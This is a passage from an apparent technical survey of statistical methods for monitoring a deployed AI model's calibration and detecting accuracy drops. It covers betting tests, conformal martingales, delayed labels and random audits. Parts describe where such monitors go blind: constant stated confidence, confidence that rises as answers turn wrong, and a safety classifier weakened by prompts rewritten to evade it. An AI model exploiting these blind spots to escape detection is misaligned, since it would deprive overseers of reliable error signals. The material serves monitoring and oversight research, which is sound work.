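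*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied the method to nine forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One of them, a dynamic factor model that summarises many economic series in a few common trends, appeared calibrated for most of the 175 monthly forecasts for the euro area. For forecasts one month ahead, its wealth stayed near 1 until late 2022, then rose sharply to around 10 million. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full sample gave a p-value of 0.815, so it found no evidence of miscalibration.

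This is encouraging for sessions in which a short failure follows a long reliable stretch. However, monthly forecasts of a numerical quantity carry more information than right-or-wrong labels, and the post-pandemic rise in inflation was an extreme change. Forecasts several months ahead also require a correction for late outcomes, which reduces statistical power.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and language models

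The classical calibration test for yes-or-no outcomes is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It sorts predictions into bins, usually ten, and compares the predicted and observed number of events in each. The result can depend heavily on how the bins are chosen. When Henzi and colleagues tested predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, different reasonable choices gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for the same predictions.

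Their alternative uses the bet described above and estimates the true accuracy at each stated probability with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. An idealised version can detect essentially every form of miscalibration, but it averages over all possible orderings of the data, which is impossible to compute for realistic samples. The practical version estimates the curve on one part of the data and bets on the rest.

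In simulations with 1,024 to 8,192 observations, this version rejected calibrated predictions in at most 1.0% of runs, below the 5% that the test level allowed. It had less power than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. When Henzi and colleagues gave the gambler the true probabilities, the two tests had comparable power, so most of the lost power came from having to learn the bet. A session has far fewer observations to learn from, so the operator would do better to choose the bets using past sessions.

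For language models, researchers have mostly used betting tests on related problems. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to estimate a model's accuracy on a bank of questions without asking all of them. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a betting test to monitor language models that grade other systems' outputs. The test raised false alarms in 3% of streams without drift, while a rolling z-test, which repeatedly compares recent scores with a fixed threshold, did so in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. The betting test detected 97% of drifts on the first dataset and 83% to 100% on the second.

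*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for monitoring calibration after deployment, since prompts, tools and the model itself can change. These papers support the general approach, but none tests a model's stated confidence turn by turn within one session. The detection times above are therefore calculated rather than measured, and they assume that turns are independent and that correct labels arrive promptly.

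### Why silence is weak evidence

The absence of an alarm can be weak evidence that the assistant's confidence is calibrated. Suppose that in one session out of five the assistant states 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, and that it is calibrated in the rest. Suppose also that the gambler uses the best bet for this gap. The test still raises no alarm within 20 turns in 90% of the overconfident sessions, so 20 turns without an alarm lower the probability that the assistant is overconfident from 20% to only about 18% or 19%.

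Falling wealth isn't proof of calibration either. At the weather station in Schwerin, the wealth from betting against the 24-hour wind forecasts exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011 but fell close to zero by the time the data ended in 2014. Arnold and colleagues found that the forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed, and the gambler lost by continuing to bet on the old direction.

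Grob and colleagues found the same pattern in US inflation forecasts. For one-month forecasts from the dynamic factor model, the wealth reached about 10,000 in the 1990s, when the forecasts were too uncertain, then fell in the early 2000s, when they were too confident. An operator should therefore record the highest wealth so far. Ville's inequality applies to that maximum, so an alarm remains valid even if the wealth later drops.

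A different test could provide evidence that the assistant is reliable. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, has an upper limit for rejecting the null hypothesis and a lower limit for accepting it. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), betting with likelihood ratios is equivalent to Wald's test without the lower limit. Betting therefore never accepts the null hypothesis, however low the wealth falls.

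To rule out serious overconfidence, the bookkeeper could add a second gambler who tests the null hypothesis that accuracy is at most 70% on every turn. A right answer multiplies this gambler's wealth by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a wrong one divides it by 3. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the wealth reaches 20 after about 26 turns. Ruling out an accuracy of 80% or less takes about 82 turns.

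Even this result describes only past accuracy. If the assistant made one error instead of two in the first 20 turns, the second gambler's wealth would be about 40 at turn 20. The bookkeeper could then reject the hypothesis that the assistant had never been more than 70% accurate, even though its accuracy was about to fall to 60%.

### Right on average, wrong on the hard turns

Confidence can match accuracy on average and still be useless for choosing which turns to review. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can appear well calibrated by stating its average accuracy for every question, without indicating which answers are wrong. Dey and colleagues describe a model that states 80% confidence in every answer. It gets 80% of them right, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, but anyone who knows about the confusion could predict every mistake.

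Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are old by late-2026 standards. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension.

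Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the type of question by asking the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official US life tables provided the actual probability. For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. Models marketed as reasoning models adjusted better to difficulty than the others.

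Unfamiliar subject matter can produce larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. On the culturally specific questions in *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of factual knowledge, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. If a session moved entirely to such questions, a test using the best bet would typically detect the problem in about six turns or fewer. The problem is much harder to detect when difficult turns are scattered among easy ones.

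Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant states 90% confidence on every entry. One entry in five, at random, is a foreign receipt. The assistant is right on 70% of foreign receipts and 95% of domestic entries, so its overall accuracy is exactly 90%. A gambler who ignores the type of entry therefore faces fair odds on every bet, and the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, even in an endless session.

The gambler knows whether a receipt is foreign before the label arrives, so they can do better by setting λ to zero on domestic entries and betting only on foreign ones. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 20 foreign receipts, but this takes 97 turns because only one entry in five is foreign. A 40-turn session contains only about eight foreign receipts, which typically raise the wealth to 3.4.

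An operator who doesn't know which type of entry is the problem can run a separate bet for each type. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, similarly test features of weather maps, such as the average and the spread, separately. With five types and equal stakes, the bet on foreign receipts would have to grow 100-fold, which takes about 30 foreign receipts, or 150 turns.

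Pooling labels from many sessions would supply enough foreign receipts. Dey and colleagues propose an audit for this setting, which looks for features of the prompt or answer that predict the remaining errors in a confidence score. It treats all answers to the same prompt as one unit, because they often share a mistake. The audit can find only errors that the chosen features predict, so an operator who doesn't record whether a receipt is foreign may never learn that foreign receipts are the problem.

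## Detecting a change without labels

The betting tests in the previous section need a label for every turn. If nobody checks the entries, the bookkeeper still has the assistant's stated confidence, the text of each receipt and the length of each reply. A monitor can turn any of these into a score and test whether the scores have changed. This takes no human time, but the scores can change without a change in accuracy.

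### Betting on ranks

The gambler in the first section who tests exchangeability bets on the ranks of scores, and that gambler's wealth is a conformal test martingale. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value.) The score could be, for example, one minus the stated confidence.

1. After turn t, compute p_t, the share of all scores so far that lie below the new one. A random number decides where the new score falls among any equal scores, including itself.
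2. If the scores are exchangeable, the values p_t are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Before each turn, the gambler chooses a number η between −2 and 2. The turn then multiplies their wealth by 1 + η(p_t − 0.5).

Since p_t averages 0.5, the bet is fair, and the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. With η = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. A gambler who has seen mostly high ranks will raise η.

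After a change, the new scores join the pool and make later ones look normal. If every score from turn 21 on exceeds all of the first 20, the expected rank is 0.98 at turn 21 but only 0.75 at turn 40, when half the pool dates from after the change. In a much longer session, it would fall back toward 0.5. Shaer, Bar and colleagues call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (2026).

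No test with a valid false alarm rate for every distribution can be certain to detect every change that comes after a fixed number of scores, even if it runs forever. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves this using the fact that a session that changes after, say, 20 scores differs only in those 20 scores from a session that had the new distribution throughout. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) calculates the maximum power for normally distributed scores. With 20 scores from before the change and a 5% false alarm rate, the power is at most 72% for a shift of half a standard deviation and at most 99.8% for a shift of one standard deviation.

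### A fixed reference set

Past sessions can supply many more reference scores, and these need no labels. Ranking each new score only against this fixed set keeps later scores out of the pool, but reusing the set at every turn can cause false alarms. Suppose 60% of all healthy scores happen to exceed the reference set's median. Ranks then tend to be high in every healthy session, and a gambler who learns to bet on high ranks gets steadily richer. Shaer and colleagues found that this simple version exceeded its intended 5% false alarm rate, by the most when the reference set was small.

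Their conditional version charges the gambler a penalty that grows with the size of the bet. Each turn multiplies the wealth by

1 + η(p_t − 0.5) − |η|ε, where ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The share of the n reference scores below any given value is within ε of the true share with a probability of at least 1 − δ. When it is, the penalty cancels any gain from an unlucky reference set. For δ = 10%, ε is 0.039 with 1,000 reference scores and 0.28 with the bookkeeper's 19. With 19 scores, the ranks must average above 0.78 or below 0.22 before the gambler can expect to gain. The 5% limit applies only to the 90% of reference sets that are accurate enough, so the overall limit on false alarms is 14.5%.

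Kuang and Xia avoid the penalty by calculating the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ones. The bookkeeper's 19 scores divide the number line into 20 intervals, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into the top interval, the next score falls there with probability 2/21, because the first hit suggests that this interval contains more than its share of scores. In general, the probability for an interval at turn t is (1 + earlier hits)/(n + t). Bets that are fair at these probabilities have a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

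The method was tested on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions. The score was the entropy of an image classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. With 20 clean reference images, the method detected 80% of the most severe corruptions within 28 images. The standard test needed 176, and the penalised test did not reach 80% within 5,000. With 50 reference images, the method needed 20 images, the standard test 40 and the penalised test 94. These numbers are close to the scale of a session, but the test images were corrupted from the start.

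The probabilities depend on earlier hits, so some contamination returns through them. If the shift is present from the first turn and there are n reference scores, the expected signal at turn t is (n + 1)/(n + t) times its full size. At turn 40, the expected signal is 34% of full size with 19 reference scores and 96% with 1,000.

A bet on high or low ranks also misses symmetric changes. If the assistant starts stating both very high and very low confidence, the average rank can stay at 0.5. Kuang and Xia tested three such changes with 1,000 reference scores. Within 1,000 observations, bets on high or low ranks almost never detected the change, while a bet on the distance from the median almost always did. A gambler can cover both cases by splitting the stake between the two kinds of bet.

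### Restarting the bet at every turn

The penalised test reacts slowly if the change comes late. It learns its bet from the whole history. While the scores are healthy, the best bet is zero, because any other bet incurs the penalty without any benefit. After a long healthy period, the learned bet takes many turns to move away from zero.

In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (October 2026), Liu, Prinster and Orabona present a solution with no settings to tune beyond the error levels. They treat the bet as an investment in three assets: cash, an asset that gains when ranks are high, and an asset that gains when ranks are low. A universal portfolio, a method from finance, averages over all fixed ways of dividing money among the assets and gives more weight to those that would have earned more so far. As in PITMonitor, a new portfolio starts at every turn with its own share of the initial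 unit, so the one that starts just after a change has lost nothing during the healthy period.

The share for turn s is log 2 × (1/log(s + 1) − 1/log(s + 2)). These shares shrink more slowly than PITMonitor's. The portfolio that starts at turn 21 gets about 1/315, so it must grow 6,300-fold to trigger an alarm on its own. With 1,000 reference scores, a portfolio can grow at most 1.86-fold per turn, so this takes at least 15 turns. With the equal shares of 1/40 used earlier, it must grow only 800-fold, which takes at least 11 turns.

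With a constant bet, the expected delay grows in proportion to the length of the healthy period. Liu and colleagues prove that with restarts it grows only with the logarithm of that length. But their bound has large constants. After 20 healthy turns, it limits the expected delay to about 2,250 turns even for the strongest possible shift, so it is too loose to be useful for a session.

They also prove that logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if the test uses the exact distributions before and after the change.

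1. Divide the turns from t to 2t into m windows of d turns each.
2. In a healthy stream, the probabilities that the first alarm falls in each window add up to at most 5%. In at least one window, this probability is therefore at most 5%/m.
3. Suppose the change happens at the start of that window. A fast test must now raise an alarm within the window with a substantial probability, such as one half.
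4. Only the d scores in the window differ from those of a healthy stream, and each provides a limited amount of evidence on average. Raising the probability from 5%/m to one half takes a number of scores that grows with the logarithm of m.

As t grows, short windows become more numerous, so the delay must grow too.

Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated scores from a normal distribution whose mean jumped by one or two standard deviations, with 100 runs per setting. They also used ImageNet-C, a large collection of artificially corrupted photographs, and scored each image by a classifier's entropy. All tests below used 1,000 reference scores. The table gives the median number of observations between the shift and the alarm.

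| Shift | Healthy observations first | Restarted | Penalised | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| | 200 | 43 | 44 | 50 |
| | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Two standard deviations | 0 | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| | 200 | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| | 4,000 | 30 | 122 | 141 |
| ImageNet-C, most severe corruptions | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| | 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| | 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

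On ImageNet-C, the older methods place no bets on the first 50 or so images, which explains most of their delay when the images are corrupted from the start. Otherwise, restarting helps much only after thousands of healthy observations. After 200 simulated scores, the restarted and penalised tests were almost equally fast, so the new method offers little advantage within a 40-turn session. A shift of one standard deviation took a median of 22 observations to detect even with no healthy period, but the bookkeeper has only 20 turns left after the drop. A shift of two standard deviations at turn 21 might trigger an alarm before the session ends.

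### False alarms in a session and in a service

The tests above limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Older methods instead control the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. One is CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. In its betting form, it finds the largest factor by which the wealth has grown since any earlier turn and raises an alarm when this factor reaches a limit γ. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the growth factors from all starting turns. E-detectors generalise both methods to cases in which the distributions are unknown. All these methods have an average run length of at least γ, but they may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

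Average run length is a poor guide to the risk of a false alarm in a short session. A detector that raises an alarm at turn 1 in half of all healthy streams and at turn 1,600 in the others has an average run length of about 800. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a stronger guarantee for their e-detectors, that the probability of a false alarm within the first m turns is at most m/γ. With γ = 800, the probability is at most 5% over 40 turns. At these values, the e-detector is nearly the same test as the one with equal shares of 1/40, since 40 bets that add up to 800 average 20.

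A limit on the probability of any false alarm suits a single session, because the reviewer acts on the first alarm and the session soon ends. A service with 1,000 sessions a day produces 40,000 turns a day and runs indefinitely. If the monitor were allowed a 5% chance of any false alarm over the service's whole lifetime, detection would keep getting slower, and the monitor would have to start again after any alarm. An average run length of 1.2 million turns allows about one false alarm a month, and the detection delay need not grow as the service ages. But the wealth must then reach 1.2 million instead of 20 to raise an alarm, so at a steady growth rate each detection takes nearly five times as long. The alarm also informs a decision about the service rather than about one conversation. *Retrain or not retrain* proposes conformal test martingales for deciding when a deployed model needs retraining.

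### Weighted ranks for expected shifts

If half of the entries are suddenly foreign receipts, the scores change even when the assistant handles every receipt as well as before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the ranks for such changes by weighting each past score by the current frequency of inputs like the one that produced it, divided by their earlier frequency.

Suppose two of the bookkeeper's 20 reference entries are foreign receipts, and these have the two highest scores. When half the new entries are foreign, about half the new scores rank near the top, and an unweighted test soon raises an alarm. A weighted test counts each foreign reference entry 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each domestic one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. The two foreign entries then make up half the total weight, so scores on foreign receipts spread over the upper half of the ranks and the bet stays fair.

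WATCH runs two tests in parallel. The main test uses the nonconformity score of the right answer, so it needs labels. The other test measures only how unusual the inputs are. If only the input test raises an alarm, the weights have compensated for the shift. If both do, the inputs have become too unfamiliar for the weights to help. An alarm from the main test alone suggests that the relationship between inputs and right answers has changed. Without labels, only the input test remains, and its alarm does not show whether the weights have compensated for the shift.

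Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of inputs after 500 cases in data from a US survey of medical spending. The ordinary prediction sets then contained the correct answer more often than the 90% target, so the shift was harmless. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted one did not. On three datasets where the relationship between inputs and answers changed instead, the weighted test took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for tests that tracked the miss rate directly. All of these delays are longer than a session. The weights also have to be learned from new inputs, and a session has few of them.

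The paper's main theorem requires that the next case depend only on which values came before, not on their order. Early versions omitted this condition, and Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds in their experiments, where cases are independent, but it fails in a session where an error makes another one more likely on the next turn.

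### When scores and accuracy change separately

A change in the data can be harmless, though *Retrain or not retrain* treats it as a reason to retrain. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal test martingales do not in general distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. In one of its experiments, the data contained a harmful shift from the start, but the martingales failed to detect it in a large fraction of the 50 runs.

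The opposite case, in which accuracy falls while the scores keep the same distribution, is worse for a reviewer. The null hypothesis is still true of the scores, so the guarantee against false alarms limits the probability of an alarm to 5%, however many mistakes the assistant makes. This happens if the bookkeeper's assistant states 90% confidence on every entry. All the scores are equal, so chance alone determines their ranks, and the drop in accuracy from 90% to 60% does not affect them.

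Scores can also move in a misleading direction. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, some models became more confident as they switched from right answers to wrong ones. A betting test that looks only for falling confidence would miss this change. A test that looks for movement in both directions could detect it, but a reviewer might mistake the higher confidence for an improvement.

A score is useful for escalation only if past labelled sessions show that it moves when errors become more common, so a strong reaction to any change is not enough. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing an observation to a score can only lose information about a change, and they learn a score that separates old from new data as well as possible. But that score might react to a new receipt layout that has no effect on accuracy.

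An alarm on unlabelled scores is therefore best treated as a reason to check a few entries. If the assistant's accuracy has fallen to 60% and errors are independent, a check of five entries has a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake. The chance is still 41% at 90% accuracy, so finding one mistake is weak evidence of a drop.

### Scores that change with the turn number

Many scores change even in a normal session because the context gets longer, users ask shorter questions, and the assistant may become less certain as the easy entries run out. The scores are then not exchangeable, so the 5% limit on false alarms no longer applies.

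Liu and colleagues simulated gradual shifts in the mean score. When the mean rose by 0.05 standard deviations per observation from the start, their test raised an alarm after a median of 31 observations. With a rise of 0.015 per observation, the median was 65. If healthy sessions had the faster trend, more than half of those with 40 turns would trigger a false alarm.

The obvious correction is to rank each score against scores from the same turn of past sessions, as with calibration in the first section. The penalised bet then requires all 40 reference sets, one per turn, to be accurate at once. With 1,000 past sessions, dividing the 10% allowance among them raises the penalty from 0.039 to 0.058. With 100 sessions, the divided allowance gives a penalty of 0.18. Fewer sessions reach the later turns, so the penalty is largest where drift is most likely.

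This removes the average trend but not the differences between sessions. Suppose a healthy session concerns an unusual business, and every score ranks at 0.8 among past scores from the same turn. With η = 1 and a penalty of 0.058, the gambler's wealth grows by 24% per turn and passes 20 at turn 14, although nothing has changed during the session. The scores at each turn match the reference on average over many sessions, but the bets are fair only if a score also can't be predicted from earlier turns of the same session.

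One remedy is to measure how much a session has changed since its first few turns and compare that with the same measurement from past sessions. A session that is unusual from the start then doesn't stand out for that reason alone, though its scores can still be correlated from turn to turn. Treating each past session as a single case removes the need for independent turns and allows an alarm to use verifier scores from the whole task.

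## When labels arrive late, rarely or never

Checking an entry after an alarm produces a label, but the label often arrives late. The bookkeeper may not learn that an entry was wrong until a bank statement or a client's reply arrives several turns later. The adaptive update and the betting tests against stated confidence both assume that every label arrives before the next turn.

### One delayed update becomes ten

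El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the most direct extension of the adaptive update. If each label arrives τ turns after the output, the level changes by

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With τ = 1, this is the original update. With τ = 10, the result at turn 1 changes the level for turn 11, whose result changes the level for turn 21, and so on. Turn 2 affects only turns 12, 22 and 32. The session therefore contains ten separate adaptive updates, each using every tenth turn.

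The proof for immediate labels works for each of the ten sequences. If all of them start at the level α_1, combining the results gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ τ × (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

This bound is τ times the bound for immediate labels. With τ = 10, 40 turns, a 10% target and γ = 0.05, it is 4.75, which no miss rate could violate. Lowering it to 0.02 takes 9,500 turns, compared with 950 when labels are immediate.

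An exact count gives a tighter limit. Each sequence has only four turns in the session, and three misses lower its level from 0.10 to −0.035, which makes the fourth set full. Up to 30 of the 40 sets can therefore miss, compared with six when labels arrive immediately.

### One threshold for all labels

Ten separate levels waste information, because a miss at turn 21 has no effect on turns 32 to 40. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse a single threshold that changes whenever a label arrives. Each label adds η(loss − α) to the threshold, where η is the step size. If scores lie between 0 and B and no label takes longer than d_max turns, the gap between the average loss and the target is at most

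B/(ηT) + (d_max + 1)/T.

The second term comes from labels that have not yet arrived. Once the threshold passes B, every set is full and cannot miss, but labels revealing up to d_max + 1 earlier misses may still arrive and push the threshold higher.

For a 40-turn session with a 10-turn delay, B = 1 and η = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 + 0.275 = 0.775, which even a miss rate of 87% would satisfy. Over 1,000 turns, the bound falls to an informative 0.02 + 0.011 = 0.031. The single-session bound is loose mainly because the session is short, since even immediate labels would give a bound of 0.525.

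The next table compares the options for the running example, with γ = 0.05. "Ten turns late" means the label of turn 21 arrives just in time for turn 31. Wang and Simeone call this a delay of nine, because they count an immediate label as a delay of zero. The last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for immediate labels.

| Labels | Most misses possible in 40 turns | Expected misses in turns 21 to 40 |
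|---|---|---|
| None, fixed threshold | 40 | 6.0 |
| Ten turns late, ten separate levels | 30 | 5.7 |
| Ten turns late, one shared level | 14 | 4.4 |
| Immediate | 6 | 3.3 |

The shared level reacts faster but can overshoot. Suppose the assistant gives the right account almost no probability from the first turn. Twelve sets miss before the level falls below zero, and it keeps falling to −0.44 as the labels of those misses arrive. The other 28 sets are full. If the bookkeeper carried the level over to later sessions, it would not return to zero until turn 110, 70 turns after this session ends. With immediate labels, the level never falls below −0.045.

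### When an old label is still informative

A ten-turn delay matters less if conditions last for 100 turns than if they change every few turns. El Halabi and Brandt express this as a delay-to-memory ratio, r = τ/L, where τ is the delay and L is the memory length. L is the number of steps it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 1/e (about 37%) of its initial value. If the correlation between errors k steps apart is φᵏ, then L = −1/log φ.

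Error clusters in agent runs are very short. In the software-engineering runs described earlier, an error was 37.4 percentage points more likely after a wrong step than after a correct one. If only the previous step matters, φ is this difference, 0.374, and the memory length L is about one step. The computer-use figures give an L of 1.6 steps. With a ten-turn delay, the ratios of delay to L are about 10 and 6, so a cluster is usually over by the time its first label arrives. The drop at turn 21, however, lasts until the session ends, so it has no memory length and a label from turn 21 is still informative at turn 40.

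El Halabi and Brandt tested the ratio on simulated forecast errors, mostly over 7,000 steps with delays from 1 to 40. They measured performance by the width of the prediction intervals plus a penalty for misses. If the ratio explains performance, processes with different memory lengths should perform alike at the same r. Grouping the results by r instead of τ reduced the scatter between processes by the following amounts:

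| Type of error | Reduction in scatter |
|---|---|
| Each error resembles the last (AR(1)) | 79% |
| Large errors follow large ones, in either direction (GARCH) | 46% |
| Jumps between two states with different spreads | 27% |
| Jumps between two states with different averages and spreads | 10% |
| Jumps between two states with different averages | 9% |

In the AR(1) case, adaptation generally beat the result for independent errors when r was below 1, but lost this advantage above 1. With independent errors, the delay made no difference because past errors contain no information about future ones. For the two-state processes, which are closer to the bookkeeper's problem, r explained little of overall performance. It better predicted whether scaling the intervals by the current state's spread would help, reducing the scatter in that comparison by 83% to 84%, because this scaling works only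 if the state lasts until the outcome.

El Halabi and Brandt measured how long coverage took to recover after a single lasting shift. Longer label delays made the drop in coverage deeper but not always longer. After the largest shift in the average, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40, possibly because they had selected larger step sizes for the longest delays. They averaged coverage over 100 steps at a time, so these figures cannot show whether a method would recover within 20 turns.

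The best step size for delayed labels is also unclear. El Halabi and Brandt adapt the square-root rule for γ described earlier, using the average change in the right level over τ turns instead of one. In the running example, a ten-turn delay makes that average ten times as large and raises the recommended γ from 0.058 to about 0.18. But in the AR(1) simulations, the best step size fell sharply as the delay approached the memory length. An operator who doesn't know whether errors come in short clusters or from a lasting drop in reliability therefore can't tell whether to use larger or smaller steps when the delay is longer.

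### A limit on pending cases

Waiting for a label can also take work. The bookkeeper may have to keep a query open with a client, and she can follow up on only a few at a time. Wang and Simeone model this limit as a capacity K, the largest number of turns that can be pending at once. A label is lost unless someone keeps tracking its turn until the label arrives. If labels can arrive up to ten turns late, tracking every turn requires a capacity of 11.

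An obvious rule is to track the K most recent turns. But if K is 2 and every label takes ten turns, each turn loses its place long before its label arrives, and the bookkeeper never gets a label. Wang and Simeone instead decide at random how long to track each turn. When they know only the maximum delay, the best version of their rule is simple:

1. With probability p, track the turn until its label arrives, if a place is free.
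2. Otherwise, don't track it at all.
3. When a label arrives, divide its effect on the threshold by p.

The division corrects for the lost labels. If the rule tracks one turn in ten, each label counts ten times as much, so the average adjustment is the same as with all the labels. The rule doesn't need to track turns whose set contains every account, because those sets cannot miss the correct one.

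The guarantee concerns the expected average loss, where the expectation covers the random choices. Its gap from the target is at most

B/(ηT) + (K + 1)/(pT) + e^(−K·h(ℓ/K)),

where h(x) = x − 1 − log x and ℓ = p × d_max, which must not exceed K. The last term accounts for turns that find no free place. A higher p yields more labels but fills the places more often. With K = 2, a delay of up to ten turns and η = 0.05, the bound over 1,000 turns is lowest at p ≈ 2.3%, where it is 0.23, compared with 0.031 for unlimited tracking. Over 40 turns, it is above 1.8 for every allowed p.

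At p = 2.3%, the rule receives an average of one label per session. Each label is weighted by 1/p, or about 44, so a single miss would move the threshold by 2.0, twice the range of scores. This weighting is correct on average, but one session is too short for the errors to average out.

With capacity K, the gap shrinks at least as fast as (d_max/T)^(K/(K+1)). Over long periods, a capacity of around log(T/d_max) is therefore enough to match the rate of unlimited tracking. For 1,000 turns and a ten-turn delay, that is about five places instead of 11, ignoring constants. If delays are independent and their distribution is known, the average delay replaces the maximum in this rate. The rule can then drop a turn once its label is unlikely to arrive soon.

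Wang and Simeone ran a question-answering system on 3,610 questions with simulated delays averaging 30 rounds. The target was an average loss of 30%, based on word overlap with the correct answers. With capacities of 1, 2 and 4, the rule that keeps the most recent questions received almost no labels, and its loss stayed close to 100%. It needed a capacity of 16 to reach the target. The randomized rule approached the target faster as capacity grew, and with a capacity of 32 its prediction sets were nearly as small as with unlimited tracking. Results on 2,151 medical images of tumours were similar.

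Knowing the distribution of delays helped only when delays were independent. In an image-classification test with 20,000 rounds, where long and short delays came in runs, the version that assumed independence had a loss approaching twice its 2% target as the runs grew longer. The simple rule above stayed close to the target, though with larger sets. Delays in client replies may also come in runs, for example when a client is on holiday, so the simple rule is the safer choice for the bookkeeper.

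### Labels on request

Some labels arrive only if someone asks for them. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a strict version of this problem. At each turn, the system either releases a prediction set or asks a person for the right answer, and it gets no feedback on whether a released set was correct. Escalation works the same way if people review only the cases escalated to them.

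On each turn, their method asks for the right answer with the same probability ε, whatever the case. That answer shows how every possible threshold would have performed on that turn, including thresholds never used before. The method credits each threshold that would have included the answer, giving tighter ones more credit, and divides the credit by ε to compensate for turns without a label. It then chooses thresholds at random, favouring those with the best estimated record.

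With M candidate thresholds and ε = T^(−1/3), the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(log M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where β is a setting that the operator chooses. This coverage counts every question to a person as a miss. For a 40-turn session, the method would ask about 12 times. With six candidate thresholds the amount subtracted from β is 1.07, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing that amount to 0.05 takes about 400,000 turns, or 10,000 sessions.

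Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a monitor that sorts prompts to language models into one safe and 13 unsafe categories. The underlying classifier was right on 78.5% of ordinary prompts but only 59.1% of prompts rewritten to evade it. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed level on both kinds of prompt. The standard adaptive update, which used every label, produced smaller prediction sets at similar coverage. The difference was modest given that the new method used only about 5% of the labels.

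Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing adaptively when to ask, such as only when the assistant looks unsure, can't improve the worst-case guarantee, although it may help when the data have a pattern. Their proof assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance. This assumption fails in the bookkeeper's session, because a corrected entry becomes part of the context and can change the assistant's later answers.

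### When only escalated turns get labels

Suppose the bookkeeper reviews a turn only if its prediction set contains several accounts. In the second half of the session, 12 sets contain one account and eight contain several. The right account is missing from five of the 12 unreviewed sets and one of the eight reviewed sets. The true miss rate is 6 in 20, or 30%, but she sees one miss in eight, or 12.5%. Using only those eight results, the adaptive update with γ = 0.05 would lower the level only from 0.10 to 0.09.

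The bias can also reinforce itself. If none of the eight reviewed sets had missed, the level would have risen to 0.14. Sets would then get smaller, so fewer turns would reach the bookkeeper and labels would become even rarer. By contrast, if the assistant's confidence is informative, the reviewed turns overstate the error rate of its first choices, because escalated turns are harder than the rest.

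Tu and Giesecke prove that observed data alone cannot determine coverage on turns whose labels never arrive, so more labels of the same kind don't solve the problem. Their long-run guarantee requires labels to be missing completely at random, so whether a label arrives must be unrelated to whether the prediction set missed the correct answer.

Random audits can meet this requirement by design. The bookkeeper reviews every escalated turn and a random 25% of the released ones. Each miss she finds in an audit counts as four, because it had a one-in-four chance of being found. In the example, the estimated total is one miss from the escalated turns plus four times the number found in audits. Since the released turns contain five misses, the expected value of this estimate is 1 + 4 × 5 × 0.25 = 6, the true number.

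The audit probability may vary between turns and depend on stated confidence, as long as the bookkeeper knows it and always keeps it above zero. If she never audits entries with confidence above 95%, for example, she learns nothing about errors among them.

The estimate is unbiased but imprecise within one session. Its standard deviation is 3.9 misses, and the audits have a 24% chance of finding none of the five. Auditing only 5% of released turns raises the standard deviation to 9.7. Over 100 such sessions with 25% audits, the estimated average number of misses per session has a standard deviation of 0.39, which is precise enough to be useful.

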